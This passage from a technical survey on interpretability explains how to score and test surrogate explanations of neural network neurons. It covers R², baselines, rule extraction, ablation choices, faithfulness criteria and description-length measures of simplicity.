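| 1 where the explanation applies, 0 elsewhere | 98.8% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.0120 | −0.21 |
| Group means | 98.8% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.0060 | 0.40 |

For accuracy, precision and recall, the 200 tokens in the last row count as predicted active. As with rarely true predicates, always predicting 0 has the highest accuracy. The other two rows have the same F1 but very different errors, because F1 doesn't depend on the size of the activation.

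The sample can be as misleading as the score. Many evaluations of language-model features use half highly active tokens and half random ones. With 100 tokens of each kind from this example, the explanation would apply to about 90 of the active tokens and two of the random ones, one of which would probably be active too. Its precision would appear to be about 0.99, when it is actually 0.45.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how such errors affect scores. They took explanations that matched their neurons and randomly doubled the number of inputs each applied to, then checked whether the score fell by at least a small amount. Recall did not fall for any neuron. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on an ordinary random sample, but for only 60% on a half-active sample. When they removed half the labels instead, precision fell for 46% of neurons. Correlation, cosine similarity and F1 were among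 the few scores that passed both tests. These tests are minimum requirements, and a score that passes them can still have the problems with scale and averages described above.

An average over all inputs also does not show where a tree goes wrong. In the toy tree that tests A and B, all the error comes from the leaf where A is true and B is false. *YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) used trees in the opposite direction, to predict a network's output from its activations, and recommended giving no explanation for inputs where the surrogate's error is high. For a neuron's tree, printing the spread of activations beside each leaf's mean would show readers which predictions to distrust.

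### Baselines

R² has one baseline built in, since always predicting the mean scores about 0. It doesn't show how well a wrong explanation would do.

Shuffling the trees among neurons can give scores well above zero, since neurons in the same layer often respond to similar things. Suppose a second neuron's activation is 1 if A and C are both true and 0 otherwise. Its tree's predictions have a 0.54 correlation with the toy neuron's activations, because both neurons depend on A.

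An input-only baseline is useful for trees too, because a tree's tests may be proxies for a simpler variable, even though a tree can't guess from the input as a simulator can. Suppose a neuron becomes more active as an Othello game goes on, and the tree fitted to it tests whether several squares near the edge are occupied. If the tree's R² is 0.50 and the move number alone gives 0.45, the tree mostly measures how late it is in the game.

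Singh and colleagues' comparisons with the lasso and RIPPER show that the form of the tree helps, but the team didn't report a shuffled or input-only baseline. Every leaf in their trees held at least 50 positions, which limited how much noise the trees could memorise. It is less clear how much of their scores another neuron's tree could have matched.

### Early rule extraction

Researchers were fitting trees to neural networks long before language models, usually to explain a network's decisions. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that treats the network as a black box. An ordinary tree has less data for each successive split, so splits near the bottom are often poor. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy the tests leading to each split and using the network to classify them.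 In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split.

Craven and Shavlik distinguished accuracy, which is agreement with the correct answers, from fidelity, which is agreement with the network. On a heart-disease dataset, TREPAN's trees classified 81.8% of test cases correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1%. Trees fitted directly to the data classified only 71.0% correctly. TREPAN is less suited to games and language because it draws each property of a new input separately, within the limits set by the tree's earlier tests. An Othello board made that way might never occur in a real game, and the network's response to it might not matter.

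*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended an earlier method for extracting rules from a network's hidden units. One tree predicts the output from tests on the last hidden layer, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". For each of these tests, another tree uses the layer before to predict whether the test is true, and so on back to the input. The algorithm then substitutes the rules into one another to get rules that predict the output from the input.

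The substitution often made the rules unmanageable, and about 46% of the runs exceeded the limits of 24 hours or 10,000 megabytes of memory. DeepRED needed only 150 of the 256 possible input combinations to recover perfect rules from a network that computes whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. But it produced 128 rules with eight conditions each, because changing any one input changes the answer.

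Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, made this approach faster with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. It predicts the network's output from each hidden layer separately, then avoids the chain of substitutions by describing every resulting combination of hidden-unit tests directly in terms of the input. On a particle-physics dataset, ECLAIRE's rules agreed with the network on 94.6% of cases, compared with 94.1% for rules fitted only to the network's outputs. But ECLAIRE used nearly ten times as many rules, about 1,485 on average instead of 151.

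DeepRED and ECLAIRE describe whether hidden units cross certain thresholds, but neither predicts how active a unit is. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left the prediction of numerical values to future work, and Singh and colleagues' trees do predict such values. Like the older methods, these trees describe hidden units with readable tests on the input, but each tree is separate, with no merging across layers. Elhadri and colleagues' 2025 rules for the features of a tabular network also describe one feature at a time. The target is still the one TREPAN used, the network's own values instead of the correct answers.

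### How fits fail

Shallow trees fit long conjunctions poorly. Suppose a neuron is active only when five independent predicates are all true, and each is true half the time. A tree that tests them in turn has an R² of 0.03 after one test, 0.10 after two, 0.23 after three, 0.48 after four and 1 after all five. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees, which stop at four tests, may miss such neurons. A mediocre score may therefore mean that the neuron follows a clear rule that is slightly too long for the tree.

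A greedy tree may fail to make a first split if predicates matter only in combination. If a neuron is active when exactly one of A and B is true, testing either one alone does not reduce the error. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried such a task with 1,000 examples and eight irrelevant inputs. The standard tree-based learner produced no rules and did about as well as chance. ECLAIRE, which uses the network's hidden layers, agreed with the network on 91.4% of cases because those layers had already combined the two relevant inputs.

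Decision trees also fit sums poorly. For example, an activation might be the number of true predicates out of ten independent ones, each true half the time. A tree with four tests on each path then has an R² of at most 0.4, even with all 16 leaves, whereas linear regression has an R² of 1. TREPAN addresses this by allowing tests such as "at least three of these five conditions are true". When a tree fits a neuron poorly, comparing it with a linear formula is an easy way to check whether the neuron's activation is a sum.

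A feature that rarely activates may provide too little data to fit. If its activation is 1 on only 30 training inputs and 0 elsewhere, and each leaf must hold at least 50 inputs, no leaf can predict more than 0.6. Adding more active inputs to the training set helps, but they must then get less weight in the leaf means, or the tree will predict activations that are too high. The test set also needs enough active inputs, because if it contains only two, R² depends almost entirely on them.

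Trees can also change a great deal when the data change slightly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran REM-D, an optimised version of DeepRED, on five different splits of their synthetic dataset. It produced 3,337 rules on average, with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE produced 87 on average, with a standard deviation of 16. They attribute the difference to decision trees' sensitivity to their training data, which REM-D increases each time it substitutes one set of rules into another.

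A single tree has a milder form of this problem. Suppose predicate D agrees with A on 99% of inputs. In a random sample of 200 inputs, they have a 13% chance of never disagreeing, in which case the program chooses between them arbitrarily. Refitting the tree on resampled games and counting how often each predicate appears will reveal many of these near-ties. But if A and D agree throughout all the games, refitting cannot show which one the neuron depends on.

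## Testing whether the surrogate is faithful

A tree that predicts a neuron's activation well may still test the wrong predicate, so researchers also check whether the tree is faithful to the network. They use "faithful" for four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate predicts the activation | Compare predicted and true activations on inputs not used for fitting | R² or FVE |
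| The network behaves the same with the surrogate in place | Substitution test: run the network with the predicted activation instead of the true one | How often or how much the output changes |
| The surrogate responds correctly to interventions | Intervention test: change the input or an internal activation and see whether the network responds as the surrogate predicts | R² on the changed inputs, or the share of responses predicted correctly |
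| Each statement in the explanation is true | Test the statements one at a time | Share of statements that hold |

### Substituting the prediction into the network

The toy neuron from the previous section has an activation of 1.0 if A and B are true, 0.4 if A and C are true but B is false, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the next layer depends only on whether this activation exceeds 0.3. It does for three of the eight equally likely combinations of A, B and C.

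The tree that tests only A predicts 0.6 whenever A is true, so it gives a wrong "yes" when A is true and B and C are both false. The tree that tests A and B predicts 0.2 whenever A is true and B is false, so it gives a wrong "no" in that case if C is true. Each tree is wrong in one of the eight cases, even though their R² values are 0.50 and 0.94.

The formula "A AND (B OR C)" does better. It predicts 0.8 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

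| Surrogate | R² | Wrong answers if the cut-off is 0.3 | Wrong answers if the cut-off is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on A | 0.50 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Formula A AND (B OR C) | 0.83 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Tree on A and B | 0.94 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the surrogates with higher R² preserve the network's behaviour better, but with a cut-off of 0.3, the formula preserves it better than a tree with a higher R². If the next layer only multiplied the activation by a weight *w*, the squared error in its result would be *w*² times the squared error in the activation, and ranking the surrogates by R² would always be correct. Real networks contain many nonlinear steps, so researchers have to run the network to find out which errors matter.

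For a language model, the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the substitution. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ before and *q*ᵢ after, the divergence is the sum of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over all tokens, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. A simpler measure is how often the most likely token changes.

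Both measures need a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used transcoders to approximate the difference between a reasoning model's MLPs and those of its base model. The sparsest version predicted the same top token as the reasoning model 86.4% of the time. But the base model already agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens, and giving it all of the reasoning model's parameters outside the MLPs raised this to 71.5%. A version trained without one of the loss terms still had low activation error, but the KL divergence rose substantially when the researchers replaced only some of the layers.

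Small errors can also add up when researchers replace many parts at once. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs under study in an image generator with transcoders and compared the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts. The images looked much the same, though not identical. The paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for analysing circuits, but similar images are evidence only that the transcoders preserve the output, which they could do through a different mechanism.

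#### Agreement with the network and accuracy on the task

A surrogate can reproduce most of a network's output but miss the part that makes the network useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula's R² against those predictions, which Eshbaugh calls the linearity score, was 0.92, but the network and the formula had very different scores against the real costs.

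| Model | R² on real costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | 0.67 |

This gap is surprisingly large. For exact least-squares fits scored on the same data, the difference between the two formulas, 0.11, would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's whole error is only 0.13, so that correction would raise its R² to 0.98. It seems unlikely that such a simple fix was available. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the models were trained or from the choice of test data, and Eshbaugh gives no error bars for these scores.

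In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The linear surrogate's agreement with the network was about 0.65 both within that range and in the richest 10% of districts. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's within that range, but 0.086 lower in the richest districts, because the network was much less accurate there.

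A faithful surrogate has to copy the network's mistakes, so outperforming the network does not make a surrogate more faithful. Anyone who wants to know why a network outperforms a simpler model needs to examine the behavior the surrogate fails to reproduce, even if it is a small part of the total.

### Choosing the replacement value in an ablation

A neuron is one of thousands, and replacing its activation with almost any value may leave the output unchanged. In that case a poor surrogate will pass the substitution test as easily as a good one. Researchers therefore compare substitution with ablation, which replaces the activation with a value that contains no information about the current input. There are three common choices:

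- **Zero.** This is the simplest value, but it can be far from anything the network normally encounters. A neuron whose activation is always near 10 never produces it.
- **The mean.** This is closer to typical values, but it may also never occur. The toy neuron's activation is never equal to its mean of 0.3.
- **A resampled value.** This is the neuron's activation on another input, called the donor. The value is realistic on its own, but it may not fit with the rest of the current input.

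The choice of ablation method can change how faithful a surrogate appears. Suppose the next layer's cut-off is 0.25 instead of 0.3, which doesn't change the intact network's outputs. With zero ablation, the next layer always outputs "no", which is wrong in three of the eight cases, while with mean ablation it always outputs "yes", which is wrong in the other five. With resampling, the output is wrong whenever the donor and the current input would give different outputs, which has a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/32.

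Researchers commonly score a surrogate by the share of the ablation damage it avoids, which is one minus the ratio of the error rate with the surrogate to the error rate with ablation. The tree on A and B is still wrong in one case in eight.

| Replacement value | Wrong answers with ablation | Share of damage the tree avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Resampled | 46.9% | 0.73 |
| Mean | 62.5% | 0.80 |

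The tree and the network are the same in every row.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem for circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by replacing all the signals from outside it and measuring how close the output stays to the intact model's. Geng and colleagues made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping parts of known ones. They scored each circuit by KL divergence, and separately measured how often it gave the right answer on 100 new prompts. For most tasks, the right answer was the one the intact model gave. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better KL score gave fewer right answers.

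In one task, GPT-2 has to complete a year so that it is later than one already given in the sentence. The KL score misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits with resampling, 6.2% with the mean and 53.4% with zero. But zero did better than the mean in a task about predicting the name of the person who receives something. In comparisons between the known circuit and edited versions of it, the score misranked 3.9% of pairs with zero and 33.9% with the mean.

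They also tested circuits found by four automatic search methods in four language-model tasks. The score misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling ablation, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. Some of these errors matter little, since half the misrankings of edited language-model circuits under resampling involved a difference of one percentage point or less (about three runs out of 300). Under zero ablation, the median difference was 14 points.

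Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The parts inside the circuit still compute normally, but they receive unusual inputs, and a worse circuit may perform better on them. To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs, searched for original signals outside the circuits whose restoration corrected the ranking, and then checked the result on new prompts. This worked for 96 of the pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

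The researchers also used resampling to measure how often each circuit gave the right answer, so their comparison between replacement values probably favours the scores based on resampling. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

Replacing one neuron's activation with a tree's prediction should distort the context much less than replacing everything outside a circuit. The distortion grows as researchers substitute trees for more neurons, and it affects the ablation baseline even when they replace only one. Researchers can easily check whether their conclusion depends on the replacement value by reporting results for two or more values.

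### Separating predicates that occur together

Substitution cannot reveal a wrong predicate that always agrees with the right one. Suppose D and A always have the same truth value in the data. A tree that tests D, then B, then C predicts every activation exactly (R² = 1), so substituting its predictions never changes the network's output.

The solution is to find or create inputs on which A and D differ. One such test set contains all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D in equal numbers. When A and D disagree, the neuron follows A and the tree follows D. The tree's mean squared error on these 16 inputs is 0.27, compared with a variance of 0.18, so its R² is −0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, the next layer's answer is wrong for six of the 16.

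On a game board, this might mean changing only one square. In text, it might mean rewriting a sentence to remove a particular word but keep the topic. The new inputs should be ones the network could plausibly receive, because its response to an impossible board may reveal little about how it normally works. If no realistic input separates A from D, researchers who know which activations represent A in an earlier layer can try changing those instead. If A and D agree on every possible input, the two trees make the same predictions, and the only remaining question is which predicate the network computes.

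#### A transcoder with the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a similar failure in a transcoder. The original network outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost the same mechanism.

Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the correct output for it. The original network treats the list like any other, but training rewarded the transcoder for using few active features, and one memorised feature replaced three general ones.

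The memorised feature produces the correct output for the repeated list, but it responds differently from the original network to small changes in the input. Slightly increasing the first number changes only the first output in the original network, but changes the first three with the memorised feature. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to each input, so it differs between the two. When Olah penalised differences between the two Jacobians during training, the memorised feature disappeared. He describes the work as very preliminary, and thinks a perfect match may not be desirable in real models, where neurons represent several features at once.

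*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) made this comparison for six transcoders trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, Jacobians built from a small selection of the MLPs' own neurons were closer to the original MLPs' Jacobians than the transcoders' were, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. A tree's predicates are either true or false, so the tree has no Jacobian, but flipping one predicate at a time serves the same purpose.

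#### Copying an activation from another input

An intervention can also change the neuron itself. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons this way. To test the explanation "years", for example, they run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and save the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is" with the saved activation in place of the new one. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

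Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar explanations and swapped many activations at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those with explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect than neurons chosen by explanation or at random. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron produced the expected change.

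This result is strong evidence against using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe when the neurons are active. A neuron may respond reliably to years while hundreds of others carry the same information, so changing it alone has no effect.

### Applying several criteria together

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set four conditions for calling a surrogate faithful. They studied models that receive a table of labelled example rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. A surrogate had to meet all of these conditions:

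- Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
- Its choice of label agrees with the model's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.8.
- It survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the model named in the rule.

For a model called TabPFNv2, the surrogate was a vote among the labels of the example rows, with each label weighted by the model's attention to that row in layer 9. The vote met the conditions on 40 of 49 datasets. For TabICLv2, the surrogate averaged the model's internal representations of the examples in each class and chose the class with the nearest average. It met the conditions on 43 datasets.

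When Biloš and colleagues forced TabPFNv2 to pay equal attention to every row in layer 9, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the most common label. So the vote relies on something the model needs. But the fourth condition is about keeping only the part named in the rule, and this test removes that part. The researchers acknowledge that the test shows the attention is necessary, and that later layers may also contribute when there are many classes.

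The thresholds also need care, because the paper judges TabPFNv2 by counting datasets and a third model, Mitra, by an average. On average over all 49 datasets, the vote was 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2. The same kind of vote was 4.5 points less accurate than Mitra, and the paper says it missed the three-point limit. A reader who saw only the verdicts would not know that the average gap was larger for TabPFNv2, the model that passed.

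Several rules were almost as accurate as TabICLv2, which reached 0.864. The nearest-average rule reached 0.854, a vote among the five most similar examples 0.856, and a linear classifier 0.859. Accuracy could not show which of these rules, if any, resembled the model's computation. Biloš and colleagues say that their rules describe input-output behaviour, not the internal computation.

The rules were still useful for predicting failures. If TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should corrupt its predictions, and it did. This intervention on the input is a more demanding test than agreement on ordinary data because the rule had to predict how the model would go wrong.

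### Checking each statement

If a test in the tree affects only 1% of inputs, it can be wrong without changing any of the scores above much, but it will still mislead a reader who relies on it.

Researchers can check each test in a tree by flipping its predicate on inputs that reach it, with everything else unchanged. In the tree on A and B, the leaves imply that B raises the activation by 0.8 when A is true, from 0.2 to 1.0. In the toy neuron, flipping B in this case raises the activation by 1.0 when C is false and by 0.6 when C is true. The average is 0.8, as the tree implies, but the difference between the two results shows that B's effect depends on another condition. The tree also implies that B has no effect when A is false, which is correct.

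Low error is weak evidence that the individual parts of an explanation are correct. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder to recover a network's features, which were already known. The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. The sparse autoencoder had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

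A surrogate can also get the order of the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers. In a toy network with known logic, these transcoders could replace several successive steps with a sum of single steps. The output was the same, but the resulting circuit made it look as if the network reached its answer directly.

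Explanations in words also need testing on inputs chosen to challenge them. Huang and colleagues took 300 of OpenAI's neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and collected phrases that each explanation covered. The neurons were active on only 64% of these phrases. The explanations also covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons. Among these explanations, the original and new scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.1).

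A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The original score could miss this error because it used a sample in which half the examples activated the neuron, and "2001" would almost never appear in such a sample. Deliberately testing "2001" exposes the error.

### Why the measures disagree

Some disagreements between measures of faithfulness come from poor measurement, but others would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that rate or select the input features behind a single prediction. They sorted eight measures into three groups. Measures of correspondence test whether the ratings predict how the output changes. Measures of dependence test whether changing the selected features affects the output.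 Measures of retained support test whether the selected features are enough to preserve the output.

They give an example with four features that are either present or absent. The model's output is 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The table compares three explanations, and its last two columns use the two features each explanation rates highest.

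| Ratings of features 1 to 4 | Mean squared error for single removals | Output with only the top two | Drop without the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The ratings in the top row exactly match the effects of removing one feature at a time, but features 1 and 2 are almost useless without the others. This is possible because the features interact, as A and B do in the toy neuron.

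Shanklin and colleagues conclude that every explanation should be faithful to the model, but that faithfulness alone doesn't determine what an explanation should claim. Someone has to decide that based on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notices that tell people in the United States why a lender refused them credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

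A method that divides the joint effect equally gives 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice therefore divides responsibility accurately but is a poor guide to what to correct. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

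Their analysis covers ratings and selections of input features, but the same question applies to a tree. A tree can be used to predict when a neuron is active, to replace the neuron in the network, or to explain what the neuron depends on. A tree on D works perfectly for the first two purposes as long as D and A keep occurring together, but it fails at the third.

### The minimum set of tests

Before relying on a tree to explain what a neuron depends on, a reader should ask for at least these four results.

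| Result to ask for | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|
| R² on held-out inputs, with the scores of a shuffled tree and a simple input-only baseline | Whether the remaining errors matter to later layers, and which of several correlated predicates the neuron uses |
| Change in the network's output when the tree replaces the neuron, alongside the change under at least two kinds of ablation | Whether the tree would work on other kinds of input, and whether the neuron's effect is too small for the test to detect a bad tree |
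| R² on inputs that separate each predicate from those that usually accompany it | Whether the neuron follows some other predicate that nobody thought to separate |
| Effect of flipping the predicate at each test in the tree | How earlier layers compute the predicate, and what later layers use the neuron for |

A good R² may be enough for someone who only wants to find inputs that activate the neuron, as long as future inputs resemble the test data. Someone who plans to edit the neuron also needs to intervene on the neuron itself, because all four results could be excellent even if the neuron has no influence on the output.

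## Choosing how simple the surrogate should be

Each branch added to a tree gives people more to read, but most also reduce the error. To decide when to stop adding branches, a researcher needs a measure of simplicity and a reason to prefer one size over another.

### Measures of simplicity

A tree's depth is the number of tests on its longest path, while its number of leaves reflects its total size. A tree of depth 4 can have from 5 to 16 leaves. Depth matters most to someone who wants to predict the activation for one input, because they follow a single path. To learn everything that activates the neuron, a reader has to read every leaf with a high value.

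The usual measures of a rule list's simplicity are the number of rules and the number of conditions, or terms, in each rule. These are hard to compare with the size of a tree. For example, a four-leaf tree predicts the toy neuron perfectly, and so does the list "if A and B, 1.0; else if A and C, 0.4; else 0".

| | Tree | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Output values to read | 4 | 3 |
| Conditions to read | 3 | 4 |
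| Most checks for one input | 3 | 4 |
| Average checks per input | 1.75 | 2.5 |

The last two rows assume that a reader checks each rule from scratch and moves to the next rule at the first false condition. The list has fewer outputs but takes longer to apply.

Measuring complexity in bits puts trees, lists and formulas on a common scale. Picking one of the 320 Othello predicates takes log₂ 320, or about 8.3 bits, whereas picking one of three predicates takes only 1.6. But "D1 is empty" and "A1 is a legal move" take the same number of bits if both are among the available predicates, even though the second is far more work for a person to check.

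All these measures are proxies for how quickly and accurately people can use a surrogate, which experiments can test directly. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve using decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, so the format matters as well as the size. Lage and colleagues (2019) had people use rules to work out a system's answer, to check a suggested answer, or to judge whether a change in the input would affect that answer's correctness. Newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated variables did. A predicate that needs its own definition may therefore be harder for a reader than another test on a familiar one.

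In both experiments, people used a model to reach an answer, so the results are weaker evidence about whether they would understand a neuron after reading its tree. Such experiments are also rare. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

### The frontier of error and size

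The frontier is the lowest error achievable at each size. To plot it, a researcher fits trees with at most one leaf, two leaves and so on, then plots each tree's error on held-out inputs against its number of leaves. The researcher then removes any tree with a higher error than another tree of the same size or smaller. Refitting the trees on resampled data shows how much of the curve's shape is due to chance.

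Suppose the toy neuron's activation also varies slightly for reasons that no predicate captures, which adds 0.001 to the error of every tree.

| Leaves | Mean squared error | Reduction from the row above | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 1/2.0 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.080 | 1/8.3 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1/11 |

Choosing the tree at the curve's bend is a convention rather than a discovery about the neuron, because the bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. On a linear axis, the curve falls steeply up to three leaves and then flattens, so many people would choose the three-leaf tree. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the curve gets steeper with every leaf and has no bend.

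The surrogate's intended use is a better basis for deciding when to stop adding leaves. If the next layer's cut-off is 0.5, the three-leaf tree preserves every answer, so a fourth leaf changes none of them. If the cut-off is 0.3, the fourth leaf corrects the one case in eight that the smaller tree gets wrong.

### Minimum description length

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best tree is the one that lets a sender transmit a list of activations in the fewest bits. The receiver already knows which predicates are true of each input. The sender transmits the tree, followed by the corrections that turn its predictions into the true activations. A larger tree takes more bits to send but leaves smaller corrections.

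If the corrections follow a normal distribution with variance *v*, sending *n* of them to a fixed precision takes (*n*/2) log₂ *v* bits, plus a constant that is the same for every tree. Without the constant, and with a charge of 20 bits per leaf, a tree with *L* leaves costs

20*L* + (*n*/2) log₂ *v*.

Twenty bits would be enough to choose one of 320 predicates and store the leaf's value in about 12 bits. The table below uses the errors from the previous table as *v*. Some totals are negative because they leave out the constant, but only the differences between them matter.

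| Leaves | Bits for the tree | Total with 8 samples | Total with 24 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | **10.1** | −9.6 |
| 2 | 40 | 26.2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 34.0 | −18.1 |
| 4 | 80 | 40.1 | **−39.6** |

Predicting the mean for every input is the best choice with 8 samples, and the four-leaf tree is best with 24. The best choice changes just after 16 samples, and the three-leaf tree at the elbow is never the best choice.

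The result also depends on the code, even though the neuron follows the same rule in every case. At 5 bits per leaf, the four-leaf tree is selected with only 8 samples. At 20 bits per leaf, but with an unexplained variance of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the three-leaf tree is selected with 25 to 39 samples.

MDL therefore measures how much detail a given amount of data supports under a given code. This makes it a poor guide to readability, because researchers can run a network on as many inputs as they like. With a million inputs, adding a leaf that takes 20 bits to encode shortens the total description if it reduces the error by just 0.003%, so MDL could select a tree far too large to read.

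### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid part of this problem by first setting a limit on the error. The limit can apply to the reconstruction error or to the change in the network's loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. They train several sparse autoencoders that stay within the limit, round the feature activations as coarsely as it allows, and choose the autoencoder whose activations take the fewest bits to send.

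Researchers usually choose sparse autoencoders that use few active features per input. But a larger dictionary usually allows fewer features to be active, and each feature then takes more bits to identify. If *L*₀ features are active out of *D*, and each activation takes *B* bits, the cost per token is at most about

*L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*).

For a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the original activation vector at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

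Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, with one entry for every possible 128-token text. Only one entry is active, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the 7 bits, so the total should be about 2,006. The autoencoder's code is still the shortest of the three, but by a much smaller margin. It also explains only 93% of the variance, whereas they treat the other two codes as exact.

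Identifying an entry in that dictionary amounts to quoting the text. If the decoder contained GPT-2 itself, it could compute the activations for all 128 tokens from one quotation, using less than 16 bits per token. This code would be far shorter than the autoencoder's but would explain nothing. With enough data, the decoder's own size hardly affects the average, so counting bits does not rule out such a decoder.

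Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity. A reader must be able to understand each feature separately and combine the explanations by adding them up. This rules out running GPT-2 on the quoted tokens, because the tokens interact. Decision trees don't meet the requirement either, since the effect of one test can depend on the result of another.

Counting bits can also discourage unnecessary features. Suppose an activation contains one direction when A is true and another when B is true, and each is independently true half the time. An autoencoder can learn one feature for A and one for B, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". With three features, fewer are active on average (0.75 instead of 1), so a preference for sparsity favours them. But they take 2.43 bits per input instead of 2. If A and B always occur together, combining them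 is worthwhile, because a single feature takes 1 bit and two separate features take 2.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the researchers compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description learned features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser ones learned features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones learned small fragments. The strokes seem the most useful for describing digits, but this was the researchers' own judgement on a simple dataset. They propose description length partly to avoid expensive studies with human raters, but confirming that shorter descriptions are easier to understand would require such studies.

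### Compact proofs

Another way to measure simplicity is by the length of a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They used explanations of these networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

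The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The longest proof doesn't use this and runs every possible input through the network. A shorter proof separates the network into its main paths and shows that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. The shortest proof in the table below also uses the attention pattern to treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

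| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

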